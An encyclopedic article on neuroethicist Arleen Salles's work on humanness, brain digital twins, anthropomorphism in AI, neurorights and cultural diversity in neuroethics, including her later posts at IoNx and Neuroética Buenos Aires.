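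Salles thinks it is premature to ask which laws should protect humanness, because people have several concepts of it. Being human can mean having what animals lack, such as morality, in which case dehumanising people means seeing them as animals. It can also mean having what objects lack, such as emotions, in which case dehumanising people means seeing them as machines. The patients are probably complaining of dehumanisation in this second sense.

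She then proposes a concept taken from neuroscience. Genes limit how a brain can develop, but experience determines which synapses, the connections between neurons, stabilise and which disappear. Evers and Changeux had used this theory to explain how people acquire ethical rules. Salles argues that humanness develops through the continuous interaction of genes, brains, and social and linguistic surroundings. On this view, a technology is not objectionable merely because it changes human nature, since upbringing changes it too. Segerdahl adds that human traits can be changeable without being fragile, because language probably helps keep them stable across generations.

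This removes a bad reason for worry, but it doesn't address the complaint of the patient who feels like a robot. He is describing a harm whether or not human nature is fixed, and his doctors need to find out what the treatment did to his emotions or his sense of control. Salles also has trouble identifying anything distinctively human. Experience shapes other animals' synapses too, so she has to rely on the process being longer and more complex in humans, which is a difference of degree.

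### Digital twins and virtual brains

The HBP's brain models raised a similar question about likeness. Engineers call a computer model a "digital twin" if it stays linked to a physical object, such as an aircraft, and mirrors its condition. In *Epistemic Challenges of Digital Twins & Virtual Brains*, Evers and Salles (2021) set three conditions for a digital twin. The connection must be seamless, so that the model's output is hard to distinguish from real measurements. The model and object must exchange data in real time, and each model must correspond to exactly one object.

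How hard it is to build a digital twin depends on how complex the object is and how well people understand it. An aeroplane is complex, but its makers know how it works. The heart is simpler than the brain, and scientists understand it better. The brain has about 86 billion neurons with some 10,000 synapses each, and nobody has an integrated theory of how it functions. It also works inside a body and carries the effects of a lifetime's experience, which a model would somehow have to include. Evers and Salles name an AI designed by another AI as the one artefact that might be equally opaque.

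The project wanted virtual brains mainly for medicine. Researchers build a model of a patient's brain with a simulation engine called The Virtual Brain. They use diffusion MRI, a scan that tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, to map how strongly the regions connect. They then adjust the model until its simulated signals fit the patient's real ones. Scans of living people are too coarse to show individual cells, so researchers fill in detail from other sources, such as post-mortem brains. This raises the model's resolution but makes it less faithful to the particular patient.

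Researchers tried the method on drug-resistant focal epilepsy, which surgeons treat by trying to remove the region that generates the seizures. In a first group of patients, using each person's own connections improved the simulation. Patients whose models showed diseased regions that the doctors had not suspected did worse after surgery. This suggests that the models correctly identified diseased regions that the surgeons left in place, but it is a correlation in one group, and a clinical trial was still under way in 2021.

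Even a successful model of this kind reproduces only a few chosen functions of a brain. Evers and Salles advise the HBP not to call it a digital twin, because non-experts would probably imagine a replica of the whole organ and expect or fear too much. They find no good substitute. "Digital cousin", a suggestion from work on geological models, still implies a family likeness. "Virtual brain" still suggests a whole brain, and "computational brain model" is accurate but so general that it conveys almost nothing. They do see an advantage in the models' limited fidelity, because a full replica of a brain would raise the question of what people owe it, while a model of how seizures spread does not.

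Their evidence that "twin" misleads people is weak. They cite a 2008 study in which lay people found neuroscientific language especially compelling, but that is a different effect. They also concede too much in saying that the virtual brain appears to meet their conditions, because a model that researchers build from scans before an operation does not exchange data with the brain in real time.

Salles drew this distinction more clearly in September 2022, at a workshop on brain-inspired computing in Cetraro, Italy. In *Brain Models and Digital Twins* (2022), she described personalised models as a step towards digital twins, which would represent a brain as it changes, and noted that people often blur the two. She also criticised the idea that science is value neutral, which she named in her abstract as one of the first obstacles to discussing the ethics of brain models.

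Much of the talk dealt with patients and doctors. Salles asked whether a digital twin is a representation of the patient or an extension of the patient's body, because the answer affects consent. The rules for medical records might cover a representation, while tests on an extension of the body might need the same kind of consent as a physical procedure. She also asked who is responsible for a diagnosis that a model suggests, and whether doctors would become reluctant to question it. Patients might gain more control over their health, or lose it if doctors trust the model over what patients tell them. Most of these problems would arise whatever the model was called, so the term probably matters less than the 2021 paper implies.

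The advice on terminology had little visible effect. *Virtualization of Neurosciences and Digital Twins of Living Systems* reports that the HBP put the digital twin at the core of its scientific vision. EBRAINS's *Personalised Virtual Brain Twins* promotes a "Virtual Brain Twin" as a digital replica of a person's brain network, though this is a narrower claim than replicating the brain.

### Anthropomorphism in AI

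Salles, Evers and Farisco had already made a related complaint about computer science in *Anthropomorphism in AI* (2020), an article in *AJOB Neuroscience*. They use "anthropomorphise" to mean describing and thinking of an AI system as having human traits. Other writers had discussed how the public does this, especially with social robots, but the three looked at AI researchers.

According to Segerdahl's summary on The Ethics Blog (2020), AI researchers have described machines as learning and understanding since the beginning of the field. Those who take inspiration from the brain also speak of artificial "neurons" and "synapses", as if they had put brain tissue into the computer. Salles, Evers and Farisco argued in 2020 that this language exaggerates what the machines are like, which makes it a matter of honest communication with the public. They also thought it could damage the science,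 because neuroscientists might uncritically take AI as a model of the brain, and AI researchers might limit themselves by treating the brain as their main source of ideas.

The worry about limiting AI looks weak today. The name and basic idea of neural networks came from the brain, but their designers have freely used methods with no obvious counterpart in it. There is more evidence for the worry about exaggeration. *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, from 2024, examined 100 abstracts from a major 2022 conference on language technology. Of the 90 that referred to language models, 36 (40%) used anthropomorphic terms.

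However, the count is too strict in including phrases in which a model "solves" a problem or "writes" a text, on the grounds that numerical weights can do neither. A program that produces a correct proof has solved the problem in the ordinary sense, and a reader need not imagine a mind behind it. "Understands" is more debatable, and "feels" would be a much stronger claim. The case against anthropomorphic language is stronger for words that imply experience than for words that describe performance, so a count that mixes the two cannot establish how often researchers mislead anyone.

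Later writers have continued the argument. Mitja Kara, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, cites the 2020 paper in discussing chatbots that produce phrases like "I understand" or "I'm here for you". Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, calls "artificial intelligence" a misnomer and asks doctors and scientists to use more specific terms. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that human-likeness is a design choice developers can tune to help users. It sorts human-like cues into perceptive, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive ones, and recommends judging them by how well they serve their function. These positions can largely be reconciled, since a friendly voice in a tutoring program may help a child learn without giving its developers a reason to claim in a research paper that the program cares about her.

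### From brain research to AI ethics

By 2022 the three were applying their method to official guidelines on AI. These guidelines usually start from principles, several of them familiar from medicine, such as autonomy, non-maleficence and justice. Salles had reviewed alternatives to such principles in 2008, including particularism, whose supporters objected that principles miss the details of a case. She, Evers and Farisco now made a different objection, that the guidelines take words like "intelligence" and "autonomy" for granted. Farisco (2022), summarising their paper, presents a three-step method that considers the ethical significance of such notions only in the last step. He thinks it can help people avoid both hype and disproportionate worry.

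Salles and Farisco named the idea "responsible conceptualization" in *Neuroethics and AI ethics* (2024), which they wrote without Evers. It means clarifying concepts to improve both the research and the ethical debate about it. They apply it to the fear of conscious AI. If consciousness depends on biology, no non-biological system can have it and the fear is groundless. If it depends on the right kind of computation, a machine could have it in principle, though they considered this practically impossible in 2024. Consciousness may also have several dimensions, only some of which engineers could reproduce. On either of the last two views, they say, the concern may be premature but is not misplaced.

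This is useful because it identifies which disputes about conscious AI are really disputes about what consciousness is. It does not help someone who is unsure between the biological and the computational view decide how worried to be. That depends on how likely she thinks each view is and how bad it would be to mistreat a conscious machine, and the paper offers no way to weigh these two factors.

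They accepted a basic analogy between learning in brains and in neural networks, since both change the connections between their units. But they held that humans generalise far more flexibly and can solve new kinds of problems, while AI systems depend on their training data. AI systems have since solved problems that no human had solved, so this contrast no longer works as they drew it, and any definition of learning based on what machines cannot yet do will need revising whenever machines improve.

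Salles and Farisco also repeat the case against the term "digital twin" in brain research and note similar objections to "mini brain", a popular name for organoids, which are small clusters of brain tissue grown in the laboratory. They cite a dispute over calling cultures of human and mouse neurons "sentient". Researchers had used the word because the cells adapted their activity towards a goal, but many people take it to mean a morally significant capacity to feel.

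Salles and Farisco want neuroethicists and AI ethicists to work out overarching definitions of shared terms together. A single definition may be the wrong goal, at least for consciousness, because a neurologist needs a concept she can test at the bedside and an engineer needs one that applies to systems without a body. They also ask each field to make clear to the other how it uses the terms, which is easier and may be enough.

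Evers and Farisco have continued to work on consciousness, including a 2026 paper with Jitka Annen and others on its ethics and clinical care. A post on The Ethics Blog discusses how anyone could tell whether an AI system has feelings when its makers design it to reflect human traits. This problem is closely related to the one in the 2020 paper. A system trained on human writing can say it has feelings whether or not it does, so its words alone are weak evidence either way.

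## Neurorights, cultural diversity and her posts since 2023

In 2023, the year the Human Brain Project ended, Salles moved from Uppsala to the Institute of Neuroethics (IoNx), a think tank in the United States. She was already writing about how governments should regulate devices that record or alter brain activity, and whether the same rules could suit every country.

### Posts at IoNx and Neuroética Buenos Aires

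The International Neuroethics Society's *New and returning appointees to the Board of Directors*, dated 1 June 2026, lists Salles as Chief Research Officer of IoNx and director of Neuroética Buenos Aires (NEBA). This is the latest dated account of her posts, so she may have changed roles since.

Karen Rommelfanger, who trained as a neuroscientist, founded and directs IoNx, which the Simons Foundation's *Karen S. Rommelfanger* describes as the first think tank dedicated to neuroethics. She also started a neuroethics consultancy. In the Dana Foundation's *Why neuroethics matters in the age of brain technology*, she argues that brain data may be especially sensitive because they could help predict how a person's brain will function. An insurer, for instance, might want to know who is likely to develop dementia.

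Salles founded NEBA, an Argentine neuroethics group, and was using the affiliation by February 2023, while still at Uppsala. Her published biographies contain almost nothing about the group's activities, and it is unclear whether NEBA grew out of the neuroethics programme she had directed at the CIF.

She moved to IoNx gradually. She listed both IoNx and Uppsala on a paper in early 2023, and by about September the International Neuroethics Society's *Board of Directors* (2023) described her Uppsala post in the past tense. She was then a senior researcher at IoNx and a member of its executive board. The date she became Chief Research Officer is uncertain. CPDP also lists her on a neuroethics task force of IEEE BRAIN, an international engineering association's brain research initiative.

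She joined the International Neuroethics Society's board at the end of its 2019 annual meeting and left it in April 2026. The society is a professional association for people who work on the ethics of brain research, and its board members serve three-year terms.

Some web pages are out of date. Neuronline still lists her at Uppsala and the CIF, and CPDP's undated profile still lists her on the society's board.

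### The dispute over "sentient" neurons

One of Salles's papers with Rommelfanger continued her work on the language of brain science. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues published *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, about a single layer of brain cells grown in a dish and connected to a simulated game. The cells' activity changed during the game in ways that the researchers took to be learning, and they concluded that the cells could display "intelligent and sentient behavior". Thirty scientists, including Balci and Ben Hamed, published a response in the journal *Neuron* in 2023. Kagan's team defended the word "sentient", arguing in part that they had defined it clearly and wanted concepts that experiments could test.

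Salles and Rommelfanger wrote about the issue with a co-author from the Dana Foundation in the United States. Their paper is almost certainly "Conceptual conundrums for neuroscience", which Segerdahl recommends on The Ethics Blog for three neuroethicists' views on the language of the debate. He argues that scientists may give "sentience" a technical definition, but that the result is no longer a concept of sentience if it loses its connection to the word's ordinary use. Another post on the blog stresses the practical need for terms that researchers, policymakers and the public can share. Salles and Farisco returned to the example in their 2024 paper.

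Kagan's team have a point, since scientists often give everyday words technical meanings, as physicists do harmlessly with "work" and "force". But the word "sentient" has moral implications, because people may well have obligations to a creature that can feel. If the cells were sentient in the ordinary sense, the researchers would have to ask whether they could throw the dish away. A phrase like "goal-directed adaptation" would have described the result without suggesting that question. A definition inside the paper does little to help someone who only sees the title.

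### The neurorights debate

The wording of a problem also matters in Salles's chapter on neurorights. These are proposed rights meant to protect the brain and mind against misuse of neurotechnology. Ienca (2021), in *On Neurorights*, defines them broadly, as principles of freedom or entitlement that concern a person's brain and mental life. The foreword to UNESCO's *The Risks and Challenges of Neurotechnologies for Human Rights* (2023), the book that contains her chapter, names four candidates:

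- Cognitive liberty is the freedom to decide whether to use such technology on one's own mind.
- Mental privacy is control over the data that a device collects from one's brain.
- Mental integrity is protection from harmful interference with the brain.
- Psychological continuity is protection from unwanted changes to one's personality or sense of self.

Supporters such as the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste doubt that existing law can provide this protection and want a new international framework. Critics worry that new rights could undermine old ones, or that rights will lose their force if more keep being added. Salles mentions these worries but concentrates on how supporters frame the problem and who takes part in the discussion. Uppsala University's *Broadening the debate on neurorights* summarised her chapter in February 2023.

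Salles argues that supporters of neurorights tend to present neurotechnology as fundamentally dangerous, even though they admit that it can do good. She considers this framing an ethical choice because it makes new rights look like the only adequate solution. Drawing on the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, she adds that the danger may be partly hype. In her view, this framing can also obscure how culture, economy and politics influence what people see as a threat and which remedies they will accept.

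Another chapter in the UNESCO book, by Philipp Kellmeyer, gives some support to both sides. Many consumer headsets use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head. EEG measures the timing of signals precisely but their location in the brain only roughly, and companies often leave such limits out of their marketing. A law that assumed these headsets could read detailed thoughts would be based on advertising claims. However, Kellmeyer also describes harms that don't require mind-reading. An employer could use brain data for surveillance, or a company could combine it with phone data to build profiles and then apply them to people who have never worn a headset.

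Salles is also concerned that patients and citizens have had little say. She had led the Human Brain Project's work on engagement, and points out that the OECD, the Council of Europe and UNESCO's bioethics committee all call for public involvement. She wants people outside the field to help decide what the problems are and how to manage them, not just to be warned of threats by experts.

A worldwide discussion of rights would be hard to do well, and would need far more people than the Human Brain Project's small citizen meetings on data protection. Salles doesn't explain how to choose the participants, or what should happen if they disagree with the experts or with one another.

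Defenders of neurorights can answer that rights are minimum protections, and that people shouldn't have to wait for them until a worldwide conversation has taken place. Investment in neurotechnology companies reached $33.2 billion in 2021, 60% more than the year before, according to the book's foreword. Once a company has copied someone's brain data, that person may not get the data back even if a law is passed later. Rights also normally focus on abuse, and a ban on unlawful searches, for example, doesn't imply that the police are fundamentally dangerous.

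Defenders of neurorights could even draw on Salles's early essay "Autonomy and Culture" to argue that mental privacy is no less important in a country just because the idea came from abroad. A worker whose employer demands her brain data may need protection whatever most people in her country think of mental privacy.

This is a good argument against delay, but it doesn't show that the protection requires a new right. The worker's existing right to privacy might already cover her brain data, or a court could interpret it to do so. A paper from the Council of Europe reports that most experts want to reinterpret or expand existing human rights to some degree, and that some of them also want new ones. The debate depends heavily on whether existing rights can be extended far enough, which is mainly a legal question. Better framing and wider engagement could show which uses of brain data people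 find intrusive, but they can't determine what the law already forbids. Salles leaves the matter open. She has concerns about calls for neurorights, but concludes that they raise important issues.

### Cultural diversity and global neuroethics

Salles had been developing the point about culture for some years. In *Global Neuroethics and Cultural Diversity* (2018), Herrera-Ferrá, Salles and Cabrera described three things that a call for "global" neuroethics could mean: paying attention to unequal care for brain and mental illness, recognising that the ethical problems cross borders, or looking for one approach that combines different viewpoints. They thought the last would be difficult because it requires deciding how much moral weight cultural differences should have. Neuroethicists who ignore the differences may impose their own assumptions, while those who exaggerate them may stereotype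 the people they mean to respect.

Their examples come mainly from Latin America, where they warn against talking about a single set of values:

- In Mexico, Guatemala, Colombia and Brazil, among other countries, brain parasites account for up to 30% of epilepsy cases.
- Many patients in Mexico consider seeing a priest or a traditional healer before a psychologist or psychiatrist.
- People in Argentina often see a psychoanalyst instead of a psychiatrist.
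- Research ethics committees differ between countries in their expertise and in what they ask of researchers, and some places have none.

These warnings are useful to anyone planning research across borders, but most of them don't show that ethics itself must vary. The parasites are a medical difference. Under the single principle that research should address the diseases people actually have, scientists would study parasites in Mexico and something else in Sweden. Establishing the missing committees would be justified under every moral framework under discussion.

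A harder question is whether the brain is the seat of the self. Many neuroscientists assume that it is, but people in some cultures don't identify a person with a single organ. Salles helped to raise this question in another 2018 article, published in *Neuron* by delegates to a Global Neuroethics Summit in Korea and summarised by Segerdahl. The delegates also noted that cultures differ over brain death. When a patient's brain has permanently stopped working but a ventilator keeps his heart beating, doctors who locate the person in the brain may say he has died, while his family may see a living man. More data about his brain would not resolve this, because they disagree about what the data mean.

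A hospital could respond to this disagreement by letting families choose between definitions of death, or by keeping one definition and giving relatives more time. The disagreement alone doesn't establish who is right or what the hospital should do. The delegates mostly recommended ways to discuss the conflict: education in neuroethics, dialogue with scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and better communication with the public. These would help people understand it, but the hospital would still have to choose a policy.

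Salles returned to the subject in "Neuroethics and Culture", a chapter in *Neuroethics and Cultural Diversity*, which Farisco (2023) edited. In their 2024 paper, Salles and Farisco applied the idea to regulation. They accept that countries have good reasons to seek common principles for AI and neurotechnology, since both spread across borders. But they warn that a framework that claims to be universal can hide cultural differences that affect whether it works, and that some communities may see it as a kind of colonialism. This is a more persuasive reason to care about culture than disagreement alone. For example, a consent rule that assumes patients decide alone may fail where families usually decide together, even if the patient's own decision should still come first.

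### Neurotechnology governance in 2025 and 2026

At a conference in Munich on 24 April 2025, Salles moderated a roundtable on how states govern neurotechnology. The programme, the International Neuroethics Society's *Neuroethics 2025* (2025), lists four speakers: Diego Borbón from Colombia, Laura Cabrera from Mexico, Eduardo Demetrio Crespo from Spain and Abel Wajnerman Paz from Chile. Cabrera had co-written the 2018 article on cultural diversity, and Wajnerman Paz had commented on a draft of Salles's neurorights chapter. The four speakers were to draw lessons from initiatives in Ibero-America (Latin America, Spain and Portugal) and compare them with proposals from the United States, Spain and France.

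The region is a good place to test her views because its governments have acted early and in different ways. Chile reformed its constitution to protect people against misuse of neurotechnology, while Spain included the subject in a charter of digital rights. A constitutional right is harder for a later government to remove, or to correct if legislators misjudged the technology. Comparing such cases can show which approach suits a country's courts and politics. Salles called for such comparisons in her 2023 chapter but did not attempt them. National rules have a weakness, however, because a headset sold in Santiago may send its data to a server abroad.

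Recent work by others supports her complaint about who takes part. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a review from November 2025, found too few articles from poorer countries and the Global South. Most of the publications it covered drew their ethical themes and proposals from existing literature and experts, without involving people who had experience of the relevant conditions or technologies. The review does not show how the recommendations would have changed if these missing groups had taken part. Olalde-Mathieu and Licea-Haquet (2026), in *The need for cultural sensitivity and epistemic justice*, argue that scientists applying neuroscience in the Global South should recognise the limits of their own knowledge and stop excluding what marginalised communities know. They offer examples but no new data.

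Salles now lists "culturally situated approaches to governance and innovation" as a particular interest, according to the International Neuroethics Society's June 2026 release. In 2023, her profile on the society's website emphasised public engagement, collaboration with AI ethics and the nature of neuroethics.
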